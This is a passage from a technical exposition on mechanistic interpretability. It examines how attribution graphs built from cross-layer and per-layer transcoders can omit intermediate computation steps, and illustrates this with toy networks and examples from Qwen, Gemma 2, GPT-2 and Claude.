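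Unsigned scores are a sensible choice for pruning. If scores were signed, two strong paths that cancel would give a score near zero, and pruning might delete both, although a reader would want to see them. But a high influence score shows only that a lot of weight runs between two nodes, not whether the source raises or lowers the target, or whether removing the source would change anything.

An experiment in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* shows how much longer paths can matter. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", the 14-billion-parameter Qwen-3 model continues with "an", which fits the word "accountant" that it has not yet written. In the graph, features for "accountant" feed into features that promote "an". However, the "accountant" features might also raise the logit of "an" directly, because their output vectors happen to point in a suitable direction.

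To test whether planned-word features influence the article directly or through other features, the researchers set them to zero on prompts where a model chose the right article and multiplied their activations by five on prompts where it failed. When the rest of the model could respond, zeroing the features lowered the probability of a correct "an", and multiplying them raised it considerably. When the researchers froze all other features, leaving only the direct effect, zeroing lowered the probability less, and multiplying lowered it about as often as it raised it. The direct edges to the logits therefore can't account for the planned word's influence, and features that promote the article seem to carry much of it. The study used per-layer transcoders (PLTs), so skip-layer writes do not complicate the comparison.

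### A direct edge beside a longer path

The Michael Jordan graph contains both direct and mediated influence. The research model completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball" at 65% confidence. Features for Michael Jordan and other celebrities activate basketball features, which raise the "basketball" logit. A separate path runs from the words "plays" and "sport" through features that promote sports in general. The Michael Jordan features also have a direct edge to the "basketball" logit, which Ameisen and colleagues describe as an effect mediated only by attention heads.

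This edge is direct if the mediators are features. It is entirely indirect if the mediators are attention heads, because the Michael Jordan features are active at an earlier token and only attention can carry their output to the end of the prompt. It may be partly direct and partly indirect if the mediators are the underlying model's MLPs. One feature in the group reads at layer 1, where it already detects the pair "Michael Jordan", and it has 17 decoder vectors. Attention can carry the feature's writes at layers 1 through 16 to the final position, and 15 of those 16 are skip-layer writes. The edge may therefore include a good deal of later MLP processing at the word "Jordan". Ameisen and colleagues observe that a complex set of mechanisms seems to add information about Jordan at that token.

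They also suppressed groups of features in the underlying model. Suppressing either the Michael Jordan group or the sport group had a large effect on the "basketball" logit and a smaller effect on the other group, which supports the idea of two parallel paths. Suppressing the intermediate basketball features also had a large effect, so the longer path matters. These results do not show how much of the Michael Jordan features' total effect goes through the direct edge and how much through the longer path. Measuring that would require suppressing the Michael Jordan features while holding the basketball features at their original values.

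### Attention patterns as an uncounted mediator

Attention patterns can also mediate a feature's influence, but with the patterns frozen, no edge records it.

Ameisen and colleagues illustrate the problem with the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", where the next word should be "Sally". Transformers handle such repetition with induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. Here the head attends to "Sally" because it came after the earlier "Aunt", and the current token is also "Aunt". The graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku shows direct edges from "Sally" features to "say Sally" features and to the "Sally" logit. It leaves out the reason the model copied this word and not another, which is the match between the two occurrences of "Aunt".

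The same thing happens with a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. The model answers "B", and the graph attributes this to a feature that is active on tokens following "(B)". The graph doesn't show how the model identified 1945, option B, as the correct answer. Ameisen and colleagues later found three features that seem to mark the correct option, and interventions showed that these play a crucial part. They suspect that the features work by drawing attention to the correct option, but say this explanation involves a lot of conjecture.

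Controlled and natural direct effects may also differ when attention is not frozen. An attention weight multiplies whatever the head copies, so the pattern and the source interact, just as the drug and ibuprofen might. In the worked example with attention, the weight was 0.5 and the edge was 2. With a weight of 0.1, the same source activation would give an edge of 0.4. The edge is the controlled direct effect at the attention pattern recorded on this prompt. If removing the source would change the pattern, the natural direct effect could depend on whether one uses the pattern with or without the source. The normalization denominators raise the same issue, because a feature that adds a large vector to the residual stream can also change the scale of everything else in it.

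### Which heads carry an edge

Even with the patterns frozen, an edge between two token positions doesn't show which attention heads carried the influence. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, measure each head's part by subtraction. They compute the edge as usual, compute it again with the output of head $h$ frozen as well, and take the difference:

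$$A_{s \to t}(h) = A_{s \to t} - A_{s \to t}^{\,h \text{ frozen}}$$

The difference is the sum of all paths that pass through the head. A path through two heads counts towards both heads' scores, so the scores may not add up to the edge weight. The same calculation works for a single key-query pair, which is one connection between two positions within one head. The head computes a query vector at the current position and a key vector at each earlier position, and the inner product of the query and a key helps determine how much the current position attends to that key's position.

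In an ordinary model, dozens of heads may contribute to one edge. Draye, Lei and colleagues tried to simplify this by retraining the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 with a penalty on the number of active attention connections and a limit on how much its predictions could worsen. The retrained model used only 0.22% of its possible connections, with nearly the same prediction loss. They trained CLTs on both versions and compared ten pruned attribution graphs. Accounting for 90% of an edge's attribution took, on average, 16.1 times fewer key-query pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads in the sparse model. Inactive pairs contribute exactly zero, so analyzing one graph took minutes instead of hours.

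One of their graphs concerns the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", where features for "large" have direct edges to the logit for "small". In the sparse model, five key-query pairs in late layers accounted for 80% of these edges' attribution. In the ordinary model, the same share took more than forty heads. Features for "opposite" and features for "large" both drove the keys of the five pairs, while the queries depended mainly on features for bracketed tokens, active at the last position of the prompt. The "opposite" features thus helped determine where the model attended, but the edge from "large" to "small" does not show this.

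These findings apply to the retrained model, which doesn't just keep the original's strongest connections. On two tasks, the most important heads in the two versions overlapped by about 40–50%, but their individual attention connections overlapped by only 5–10%, compared with 2–5% for randomly matched heads. The five pairs therefore can't explain how ordinary GPT-2 completes the sentence.

Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, also use subtraction, but they intervene on the model itself. They study how Pythia models learn to match a verb to its subject, as in "The key to the cabinet is". They change a neuron's activation to its value on a sentence with the opposite number ("keys") and measure how far the model's choice of verb shifts. Then they repeat the change while holding one attention head at its original value for the connection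 in question. The part of the shift that disappears must have passed through that head.

In the one-billion-parameter model, the important neurons acted mainly through a head in layer 15 early in training and through a head in layer 13 at the end. The model's accuracy on the task stayed high, at 99% early on and about 95% at the end. A similar influence on the output can therefore run through different heads at different times, and an edge could hide this change because it sums over heads.

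### Scoring neurons by direct or total effect

The choice between direct and total effects also matters when researchers rank components by importance. Yao and colleagues score each MLP neuron by multiplying its activation by a gradient, which estimates how much the neuron favours the correct verb. In their main version, they treat the outputs of all other MLPs as constants, so the score reflects only influence through the residual stream and attention. This influence is direct in the stricter sense, with no other MLP in between. In the alternative version, the gradient also runs through later MLPs, so the score estimates the total effect.

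Neither direct scoring nor total-effect scoring seems clearly unbiased. Direct scoring undervalues neurons whose effects depend on later MLPs. Total-effect scoring can count the same effect twice, once for an early neuron and again for the later neuron that mediates it.

The choice between direct and total-effect scoring made little difference for the most important neurons. The two rankings shared 42 of their top 50 neurons, and all 18 neurons in the researchers' final circuit were in the top 35 of both. The rankings differed more further down, sharing only 356 of their top 1,024 neurons. At the end of training, the 16 highest-ranked neurons had a similar share of the causal effect under either method. By one measure, which replaces neurons' activations with their averages, they accounted for 52% of the gain from adding all 1,024 neurons to the attention heads under direct scoring, and 55%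 under total-effect scoring.

This single grammatical task relies heavily on one attention head, so the agreement may not extend to behaviour that needs many MLP steps. The comparison also uses the underlying model's own neurons. For CLT features, blocking paths through other features would not give the same kind of direct score, because the skip-layer writes would still include predicted outputs of later MLPs.

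## What it means for a feature to write to later layers

A skip-layer write predicts part of a later MLP's output, but it doesn't show why the MLP produces that output. If a feature that reads at layer 5 also writes to layer 6, the layer-6 MLP could add the predicted vector for at least three reasons.

### Parallel computation, amplification and new computation

The two layers may be computing the same feature in parallel. In their paper on crosscoders, which are sparse dictionaries whose features span several layers, Lindsey and colleagues describe successive layers as "almost parallel branches", because layer 6 reads the same residual stream as layer 5, plus what layer 5 has just added. If a model has more layers than a computation has steps, it can therefore split one step between neurons in both layers, which respond to the same input and jointly represent the feature. Lindsey and colleagues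 call this cross-layer superposition.

Layer 6 may instead be amplifying the feature, with its MLP detecting the vector that layer 5 wrote and adding more of it. The feature would stay in the residual stream without a skip-layer write, but the new output from the layer-6 MLP requires one.

The remaining possibility is that layer 6 computes something new from what layer 5 wrote. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues give an example from the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model in their review of circuit tracing. Given "The state containing Dallas has its capital in", the model activates "Texas" features and then "say Austin" features, although the graph also has shortcut paths from "Dallas" to "Austin". Suppose a CLT had a "Dallas" feature that wrote the vector for "Texas" to a later layer. The graph could then show a direct edge from "Dallas" to "say Austin" even where the model had worked out the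 state first, and that edge would look like another shortcut.

Treating the feature as one unit is reasonable for parallel computation or amplification, since no other concept comes between the source and the target. But when there is new computation, the graph shows a mediated step as a direct edge. Descriptions of CLTs do not always separate these cases. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) explains that a feature may keep influencing later layers, "possibly after being transformed by the model's intermediate computations". If the transformation produces a different concept, a reader of the graph would want that concept shown as a separate node.

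### The case for cross-layer features

Cross-layer superposition is one argument for CLTs. If two layers compute a feature together, a per-layer transcoder (PLT) has to represent one computation as two features. Amplification is another argument, because transformers may need a lot of it. Ameisen and colleagues note that the norm (length) of the residual stream vector grows exponentially from layer to layer in many models, and they observed this in their research model.

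One conjecture is that this growth makes room for new information. A layer could delete old information by writing its exact negative, but it can also make the old information less prominent by writing new information at a larger scale. Normalization then divides the whole stream by a larger number, which shrinks the older vectors. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, the norm grows by about 4.5% per layer. A vector written near the start and never amplified would end up about an eighth as large relative to the stream, since $1.045^{48} \approx 8.3$. To keep a feature readable, later MLPs have to keep amplifying it. PLTs represent this amplification with a new feature at each layer, while a CLT can represent all of it with one feature.

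Long chains of duplicate features are also fragile. If the transcoder at one layer has not learned its copy of the feature, a researcher working backwards from the output cannot trace the chain past that layer. Ameisen and colleagues call this "chain-breaking". For example, if each of seven transcoders had a 90% chance of learning its copy, independently of the others, all seven would learn it only 48% of the time. With a CLT, the researcher can go straight from a late target to the early layer where the feature reads.

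Lindsey and colleagues expect that training a separate dictionary for each layer and merging the duplicates afterwards would be difficult in practice, partly because randomness in training may make similar features come out differently at each layer. They compared a crosscoder covering every layer of an 18-layer model with 18 separate sparse autoencoders. For the same total number of features, the crosscoder had a substantially lower loss, a measure that combines reconstruction error and sparsity, so much of what the separate autoencoders learned was redundant. At least for large training runs, the crosscoder needed about twice as much training compute as the separate autoencoders to reach the same loss.

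This comparison probably overstates the case for CLTs. The crosscoder reconstructed the residual stream, where a vector written once is still present at later layers, so some redundancy is inevitable even if later MLPs do nothing with the vector. A CLT reconstructs MLP outputs, so it gains nothing from this persistence.

Lindsey and colleagues also argue, more philosophically, that moving from neurons to features and then to cross-layer features takes researchers further from the literal model but frees them from incidental details of how the model fits a computation into its layers. They think it quite plausible that the gain in interpretability justifies a less literal description.

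### The Copenhagen example

Ameisen and colleagues illustrate the benefit and the cost with the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", whose answer is "Denmark". The PLT graph contains a path of length 7 made entirely of Copenhagen features. The CLT graph collapses them into features that read at layer 1, so a reader has far fewer nodes to interpret.

The paper gives an average path length of 2.3 for a CLT and 3.7 for PLTs, each with 10 million features. These figures probably describe only the capital analogy prompt, because the table lists each one beside a link to a single graph for that prompt. Other tables in the paper also pair numbers with individual graphs. If the figures do describe one prompt, each is an average over the paths within a graph, weighted by their influence. The paper doesn't say outright whether they come from these two graphs or from a larger set of prompts.

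Ameisen and colleagues also measured how much of the embeddings' influence on the logits arrives over paths of up to a given length, averaged over many passages of ordinary text. With the CLT, the influence arrives over shorter paths. But path length measures only simplicity, and a CLT can also shorten a path by leaving out a real intermediate step.

In the Copenhagen example, the CLT may have left out such a step. In the PLT graph, Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, which starts a chain of Copenhagen and Denmark features that reinforce each other. A transformer has no loops within a single pass, so the Copenhagen features must raise Denmark features in later layers, which then raise Copenhagen features in still later layers. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that CLT graphs do not show this chain. They say the CLT is mechanistically unfaithful to the extent that the underlying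 model also works this way.

The CLT graph cannot show the reinforcement because its Copenhagen features read at layer 1, so their activations are fixed before any of the Denmark features that would reinforce them become active. If the reinforcement is real, the apparently simple amplification of "Copenhagen" depends partly on a newly computed feature, "Denmark". Suppressing Denmark features in the underlying model should then weaken the later representation of Copenhagen, but the CLT graph has no edge that predicts this. The PLT graph is only suggestive evidence for the reinforcement because it also describes a replacement model.

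### Evidence from decoder vectors

A CLT feature's decoder vectors show how strongly it writes to each layer. Ameisen and colleagues found that some features write mainly to one layer or a few, others write strongly all the way to the last layer, and most fall in between. A broad spread could reflect parallel computation, amplification or new computation. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge the same ambiguity in their crosscoder results. Many features seemed to form gradually over several layers, as cross-layer superposition would predict, but one layer may instead have produced such a feature and the next layer may have amplified it.

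Decoder norms can also be misleading. *fmxcoders* (2026) examines crosscoders that cover eight points in the residual stream in the middle layers of each model. It reports that on average only one or two layers effectively drove a feature's activation, even though the feature's decoder norms were spread evenly across layers, which suggested a cross-layer feature. This result doesn't carry over directly to CLTs, whose features read at a single layer by design, but it is a reason not to judge what a feature does from its decoder norms alone.

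Lindsey and colleagues also found that the decoder vectors of most crosscoder features drifted substantially in direction across layers, even where the feature remained strong, although their directions were much more stable than chance. If later layers simply amplified a feature, its direction would probably stay the same. In another experiment, they compared the vectors of features present both before and after an MLP. The two vectors were positively correlated on average, but the correlation was fairly weak and varied a lot. They suggest that MLPs relay many features to a different axis without changing them nonlinearly.

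Skip-layer writes might mainly capture this kind of linear relay. Lindsey and colleagues discuss this hypothesis and a difficulty with it in their review of circuit tracing. A skip transcoder is a PLT with an added linear map from the MLP's input to its output. This map can pass earlier features on, giving them "effective decoders" in later layers with far fewer resources than a CLT needs. If linear relay explained the advantage of CLTs, skip transcoders should have most of that advantage too.

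On GPT-2, skip transcoders had lower reconstruction error than ordinary per-layer transcoders (PLTs) at the same sparsity, but didn't significantly increase the share of influence on the output that could be traced back to the prompt. On a one-billion-parameter Llama model, they gave some advantage, though less than cross-layer transcoders (CLTs). The researchers suspect that the linear maps also pass on errors from earlier layers, so the hypothesis may still be partly right. They list as an open question what cross-layer connections correspond to in the underlying model.

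### A chain with a missing step

A small example shows how a CLT can predict every MLP output correctly and still leave out a step. Suppose that on one prompt the layer-1 MLP writes a feature A with value 3. The layer-2 MLP reads A and writes a feature B in a direction at right angles to A's, with value

$$B = \text{ReLU}(A - 1) = 2$$

where ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. A feature C in layer 3 reads only B's direction, so its input is 2. As in the earlier worked example, there is one token, no attention, and normalization has no effect.

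A PLT graph shows a path from A to B to C, since a layer-2 feature has to account for B. The graph has no direct edge from A to C because C does not read A's direction.

Now suppose A is always 0 or 3 in the training data. B is then 0 or 2, so it always equals two thirds of A. A CLT can give its A feature a second decoder vector that writes two thirds of A's value in B's direction at layer 2. This CLT reconstructs both MLP outputs perfectly with one active feature, where the PLTs need two. Its graph has a direct edge from A to C with weight $3 \times \tfrac{2}{3} = 2$, and no node for B. The whole edge comes from the skip-layer write, so none of it is direct with respect to the underlying model's MLPs.

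The obvious experiment is to set A to 0. In the underlying model, B falls to 0 and C loses its input of 2. The CLT predicts the same loss, so the result doesn't show whether there was a step in between. Other values of A do reveal a difference:

| Value of A | Input to C in the underlying model | Input to C predicted by the CLT |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 |
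| 6 | 5 | 4 |

At $A = 1.5$, the CLT predicts twice the true input because it has replaced a function that stays at zero until A exceeds 1 with a straight line through the two training points. A PLT trained on the same data might also learn the straight line, since its layer-2 feature could read A and write two thirds of it in B's direction. It would then make the same error at 1.5, but its graph would still have a node between A and C.

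Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, shows that training can produce a similar mismatch even with a single layer. The original model takes the absolute value of each number in a list, which requires one ReLU neuron for positive values and another for negative ones. A transcoder trained on random lists recovered these neurons almost exactly. Olah then repeated one list, with ones in the first three places and zeros elsewhere, until it made up 5% of the data. The transcoder learned an extra feature for that list because using one feature was sparser than using three, even though the original model treats the list like any other.

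Olah argues that a transcoder's mechanism can diverge from the underlying model's only up to a limit, because the transcoder must match the model's state after every nonlinear step. This limit seems looser for a CLT. In the A–B–C chain, the CLT matches the MLP output at both layers on all its training data, but it gets from A to B without the second nonlinear step.

More varied training data would rule out the straight line but would not necessarily restore the missing step. Suppose layer 1 computes A as $\text{ReLU}(z)$ from some quantity $z$ in its input. Then

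$$B = \text{ReLU}(\text{ReLU}(z) - 1) = \text{ReLU}(z - 1)$$

for every value of $z$. A second CLT feature at layer 1 could compute B directly from $z$ and write it to layer 2. It would be correct on every possible input, including those where A is 1.5, yet the graph would still omit the step from A to B. To expose the omission, a researcher would have to change A after layer 1 has computed it. B would then change in the underlying model but not in the CLT's account, because the second feature reads $z$. This solution requires as many active features as the PLT's, so sparsity does not favour it, but the training loss does not penalize it for leaving out the step either.

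These solutions show only what a CLT could learn, but *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports that CLTs trained on a toy model do skip steps in this way.

### Telling the cases apart

Researchers have proposed two criteria for distinguishing a multi-step computation from cross-layer superposition. One is whether the intermediate result lies in a different subspace from the later one, that is, whether the layers write in largely unrelated directions. In the A–B–C chain, the CLT feature's decoder vector for layer 1 is at right angles to its decoder vector for layer 2. Layer 2 is therefore not just adding more of A, which suggests it computes something new. This check takes little compute because it needs only the decoder vectors.

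However, the drift that Lindsey and colleagues observed makes different directions weaker evidence of different concepts. If MLPs often relay a feature along a new axis, two decoder vectors at right angles may still represent the same concept. It would help to know whether the later output is proportional to the earlier feature, as in a linear relay, or depends on it in a more complicated way, as B depends on A. Finding out requires testing the underlying model at several values of A.

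The other criterion is whether the behaviour persists when researchers remove the earlier layer's contribution from the later MLP's input but leave it in the residual stream for everything else. If the layers compute in parallel, the later MLP should still produce its output, because it responds to an input that both layers share. In the A–B–C chain, removing A from the input to layer 2 reduces B from 2 to 0, and C loses its entire input.

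Cutting the handoff can also disrupt amplification. Suppose layer 1 writes a feature with value 1, layer 2 detects it and adds 2 more in the same direction, and C reads the total of 3. Cutting the handoff reduces C's input to 1. If C's threshold is 2, it switches off, just as it would if layer 2 had computed something new. So a broken behaviour is evidence against purely parallel computation, but researchers still have to examine what layer 2 wrote to tell amplification from new computation.

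Removing one feature's vector from a layer's input is easy in a toy model that gives every feature its own direction. In a large language model, feature directions overlap, so the removal also disturbs other features, and those disturbances may cause part of any change in behaviour.

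## Evidence that cross-layer transcoders skip intermediate steps

In the A–B–C chain, a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) could skip a step and still predict every MLP output. Researchers can most easily check whether training produces such CLTs by using small networks whose mechanism they know because they built it. An early test of this kind used an ordinary transcoder to explain a single layer.

### A transcoder that memorizes a list

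In his August 2025 note, Olah points out that a transcoder can have interpretable features and small errors and still be wrong about how the model computes its output. For a sparse autoencoder, those two properties are enough to give a valid description of what a vector contains.

His example is the network that takes absolute values, where the transcoder learned an extra feature for one repeated list, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \ldots)$. Olah calls this a datapoint feature. It adds the following to the output:

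$$p \cdot \text{ReLU}(\lambda\, p \cdot x - b)$$

The inner product $p \cdot x$ measures how closely the input list $x$ resembles $p$, and $\lambda$ and $b$ are learned constants. Suppose $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 2$. When the input is $p$, the inner product is 3, the ReLU returns 1, and the feature adds exactly $p$ to the output. The ordinary features for the first three positions shift during training so that they stay inactive on $p$, because otherwise the output would be too large.

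If the first input number rises from 1 to 1.1, the network returns $(1.1, 1, 1)$ in the first three positions. The transcoder instead returns $(1.1, 1.1, 1.1)$, provided the other features stay inactive, because the datapoint feature's activation rises to 1.1.

Datapoint features formed only when the data contained repeats and training rewarded sparsity, and the amount of memorization depended on the product of the two. Olah notes that such a feature would be accurate if the underlying model had also memorized the list. Repeated text is therefore hard to interpret in a real language model, because a feature dedicated to one passage may reflect memorization by the model, the transcoder or both.

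### Jacobian matching

A Jacobian, the table of derivatives introduced with the edge formula, can detect this kind of error. For the first three positions, the Jacobians of the network and the transcoder at $p$ are

$$J_{\text{MLP}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{transcoder}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

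In the network, each output depends only on its own input. In the transcoder, each output depends on all three. Olah therefore proposes adding a penalty to the training loss, the sum of the squared differences between the entries:

$$\left\| J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{transcoder}} \right\|_F^2$$

The penalty here is 6 because the two Jacobians differ by 1 in six entries, even though the reconstruction error at $p$ is zero. Computing the full Jacobians for a real MLP would take too much compute, so one can instead multiply both by the same random vector and compare the results. On average, this gives the same penalty up to a constant.

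In the toy model, this removed the datapoint feature, although the ordinary features for the first three positions remained slightly off. A transcoder might also exploit a sparsity penalty that depends on activation size by learning barely active features with large weights. These features would change the Jacobian considerably but add little to the penalty. The tanh penalty reduces this problem because it comes closer to counting active features.

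A perfect match between a transcoder's Jacobian and that of the MLP it replaces may not be desirable. If a model spreads one feature over ten neurons that also help represent other things, the MLP's Jacobian should contain one strong pattern for the feature and nine weak ones that are side effects of superposition. Olah would not want a transcoder to reproduce the weak ones. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* finds that on late layers of Gemma 3, transcoders match the MLP's Jacobian somewhat less closely than a sparse selection of the model's own neurons does.

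### From one layer to many

Olah uses an analogy with sorting to explain why a transcoder's mechanism can diverge only so far from the model's. Many algorithms can sort a list, but two algorithms whose memory has to match after every step are probably the same. The analogy suits per-layer transcoders (PLTs) better than CLTs. A CLT also has to reproduce every intermediate state of the list, but its features can predict many layers from one early input, so it can compute each state from the original list instead of the previous state, as a lookup table could do without sorting the list.

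### A Boolean network with two steps

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a paper listed by the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, tests whether CLTs learn such lookup tables. The work began as a one-week research sprint. The researchers set the weights of a small network by hand so that it computes

$$(a \text{ XOR } b) \text{ AND } (c \text{ XOR } d)$$

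XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. Each input is either +1 (true) or −1 (false), so there are 16 possible inputs. The network has two MLP layers, numbered 0 and 1, and no attention. Layer 0 has four neurons:

$$\begin{aligned} e &= \text{ReLU}(a - b - 1), & f &= \text{ReLU}(b - a - 1), \\ g &= \text{ReLU}(c - d - 1), & h &= \text{ReLU}(d - c - 1) \end{aligned}$$

One of $e$ and $f$ equals 1 if $a$ and $b$ differ, and both are 0 if they match. The other two neurons do the same for $c$ and $d$. Layer 1 has a single neuron that combines the results:

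$$i = \text{ReLU}(e + f + g + h - 1)$$

| Input $(a, b, c, d)$ | Active neurons in layer 0 | Output $i$ |
|---|---|---|
| (1, −1, 1, −1) | $e$ and $g$ | 1 |
| (1, −1, 1, 1) | $e$ | 0 |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | none | 0 |

The output is 1 on four of the 16 inputs. Each of the nine values, $a$ to $i$, has its own direction in the residual stream, so the researchers can change one without disturbing the others.

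A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) with 32 features per layer and a per-layer transcoder (PLT) were trained on all 16 inputs, and both reconstructed the MLP outputs perfectly. However, with enough features and a strong enough sparsity penalty, no layer-1 feature in the CLT was ever active. About two layer-0 features were active per input on average, and they produced the entire output of layer 1 through their skip-layer writes. An attribution graph built from this CLT would have no node for the step that combines the two XORs.

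Only eight of the CLT's layer-0 features were ever active. Four of them corresponded to the four inputs with a true answer, and wrote the correct intermediate values and the correct final output directly. The others detected when one of the XORs was false and cancelled the corresponding values. Together they form a lookup table. A single feature can recognize a whole input, as this one does for $(1, -1, 1, -1)$:

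$$\text{ReLU}(a - b + c - d - 3)$$

It equals 1 on that input and 0 on the other 15. Four such features, one for each true case, add up to $i$ on every input without using $e$, $f$, $g$ or $h$. (These weights illustrate the principle and are not those of the trained CLT.)

The PLT, by contrast, learned the real second step. Its layer-1 features read only the directions of $e$ to $h$ and were active only when the answer was true. The PLT could have used a lookup table too, because the residual stream at layer 1 still contains the original inputs. But that would have required active features at layer 1, so the graph would still have had a node for that layer.

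### How much the toy result proves

A CLT is meant to show how this particular network computes the function, so the number of steps matters even though a single layer could compute it. If the layer-1 neuron is removed, nothing writes the output. Breaking the connection between the two layers also stops the network from working, so the layers aren't computing the same thing in parallel.

A more demanding test would use inputs that the CLT never saw in training. With the illustrative features above, the two accounts give the same results on all 16 inputs but can differ elsewhere. For $a = 1.5$, $b = -1.5$ and $c = d = 1$, the network gives $e = 2$ and therefore $i = 1$, while all four lookup features stay at zero. Running the trained CLT and PLT on inputs like this would show whether skipping the step leads to wrong predictions, and whether the PLT makes fewer of them.

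Such a test may be enough for people who care about circuits mainly for their predictions. But a CLT can be right on every input and still leave out a step, as the A–B–C chain showed. Changing an intermediate value can reveal the omission. In the Boolean network, setting $e$ to zero after layer 0 has computed it changes $i$ from 1 to 0 on the input $(1, -1, 1, -1)$. The lookup feature reads only the original inputs, so it still predicts 1.

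With so few inputs, a lookup table also needs unusually few features. If the function took $k$ pairs of inputs and checked that the two inputs in every pair differ, the two-layer network would need $2k + 1$ neurons, while a lookup table would need $2^k$ features. That is five neurons and four features for two pairs, but 21 neurons and 1,024 features for ten. The researchers acknowledge that shortcuts may be infeasible in larger settings, which would force a CLT to learn the intermediate steps. But language models may still have shortcuts that don't require a complete table, since a CLT only has to cover combinations that are common in its training data.

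### Why the sparsity penalty favours shortcuts

A larger lookup table doesn't necessarily have a larger sparsity penalty, because the penalty depends on the features active on a given input. A table with a thousand entries may have only one active at a time.

Skip-layer writes are also cheap. The sparsity penalty of Ameisen and colleagues uses the norm of all of a feature's decoder vectors joined into one long vector. If a feature has $N$ decoder vectors, each of norm $r$, the joint norm is

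$$\sqrt{r^2 + r^2 + \cdots + r^2} = r\sqrt{N}$$

The joint norm of $r$ decoder vectors, each with norm $N$, is $\sqrt{r}N$, while their separate norms add up to $rN$. For 16 vectors, the joint norm is $4N$ and the sum is $16N$. TopK transcoders limit how many features can be active, and a feature's extra decoder vectors don't count toward that limit.

The tanh function makes the discount larger for strongly active features. Let $q$ be the value inside the tanh for a feature with one decoder vector, that is, the constant $c$ times the norm times the activation. The table compares the penalty, in units of $\lambda$, for one feature that writes to 16 layers and for 16 features that write to one layer each:

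| Arrangement | Weak activity ($q = 0.1$) | Strong activity ($q = 1$) |
|---|---|---|
| One feature, joint norm | $\tanh(0.4) \approx 0.38$ | $\tanh(4) \approx 1.00$ |
| One feature, norms added inside the tanh | $\tanh(1.6) \approx 0.92$ | $\tanh(16) \approx 1.00$ |
| Sixteen features | $16\tanh(0.1) \approx 1.59$ | $16\tanh(1) \approx 12.19$ |

If a layer-1 feature can predict what happens at the next 15 layers, training favors using it. This is appropriate when later layers only amplify the feature or compute it in parallel, but training favors it just as strongly when they compute something new, and the reconstruction loss does not counteract this.

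### GPT-2 small and Gemma 2

Nobody knows the true circuit in a language model, so researchers can only look for signs that a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) skips intermediate steps. If early features produce outputs that later features would otherwise produce, the CLT should have many active features in early layers and few in late layers.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests this on GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model. The researchers trained a CLT and a set of PLTs on 100 million tokens of web text, with 10,000 features per layer and an average of 12 to 15 active per layer. The number of active features (L0) was much higher in the CLT's layer 0 than in its later layers, often by more than a factor of three, but was similar across all layers in the PLTs. They trained both on all layers jointly and standardized the activations, so the pattern seems to come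 from the CLT's architecture rather than from the layers themselves.

However, a perfectly faithful CLT would also have fewer active features in later layers, because it represents a persistent concept only once. We can't tell from the L0 pattern whether the later features that early ones replace were duplicates or separate steps. It would be stronger evidence of skipped steps if a layer had no active CLT features even though its neurons clearly mattered to the output, as happened in the Boolean network.

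For Gemma 2, with two billion parameters, the researchers compared two existing sets of transcoders, a CLT trained by Hanna and Piotrowski and the PLTs from Gemma Scope. On each prompt, they collected all positive edges in the attribution graph and computed the share of the total weight that came from features in layers 0 to $n$:

$$\text{share}(n) = \frac{\sum_{\ell=0}^{n} \sum_{j \in E_\ell} w_j}{\sum_{\ell=0}^{\ell_{\max}} \sum_{j \in E_\ell} w_j}$$

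Here $E_\ell$ is the set of positive edges from features in layer $\ell$, $w_j$ is the weight of edge $j$, and $\ell_{\max}$ is the last layer. With PLTs, the share rose roughly linearly, so all layers contributed about equally. With the CLT, it jumped at layer 1, and nearly all the weight came from layers 0 and 1.

The prompts were an equal mix of memorized texts such as the MIT licence, sentences the researchers wrote, and random sentences from the internet. The researchers report 60 prompts in the main description but 45 in a figure caption, so it's unclear how many the published curves cover.

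The measure is also biased towards early layers for CLTs, because it counts an edge's weight towards the layer where the source feature reads. A layer-0 feature's edge counts towards layer 0 even if most of its weight comes from the feature's write to layer 20. The jump shows that this CLT explains late MLP outputs with very early features, as the theory predicts. But some of those features may simply persist or be amplified, and the two sets of transcoders came from different training runs, so the architecture may not account for the whole difference.

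### The MIT licence

In one case, the two kinds of graph also support different explanations of the same output. Gemma 2 has memorized the MIT licence, a short text attached to much free software. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", it assigns "sell" a probability close to 1.

In the PLT graph, two groups of late features produce this prediction. One promotes forms of "sell", including "sold" and "selling". The other responds to lists of present-tense verbs and promotes verbs in that form, such as "edit", "build" and "install". Together they favour "sell". The PLT graph thus suggests that the model applies general grammar to the licence, while a few features add what it has memorized.

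The CLT graph also has a feature that promotes "sell" and one that responds to exactly the commas in this list of verbs. But these connect mainly to features in layers 0 and 1, which either identify single tokens or are active almost everywhere. The researchers found no counterpart to the present-tense group. This graph suggests that the model recalls the licence from a lookup table, making little use of general grammar.

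To check whether the present-tense features were specific to the licence, the researchers had a language model write 20 prompts with lists of present-tense verbs and 20 control prompts. The features were active at the expected positions in 11 of the 20 test prompts and in none of the controls. The researchers then steered the underlying model with the features' direction at a strength of −0.7. This changed the model's prediction on the licence from "sell" to "selling". On a made-up licence with a similar list, it shifted the predictions towards words like "publishing" and "printing".

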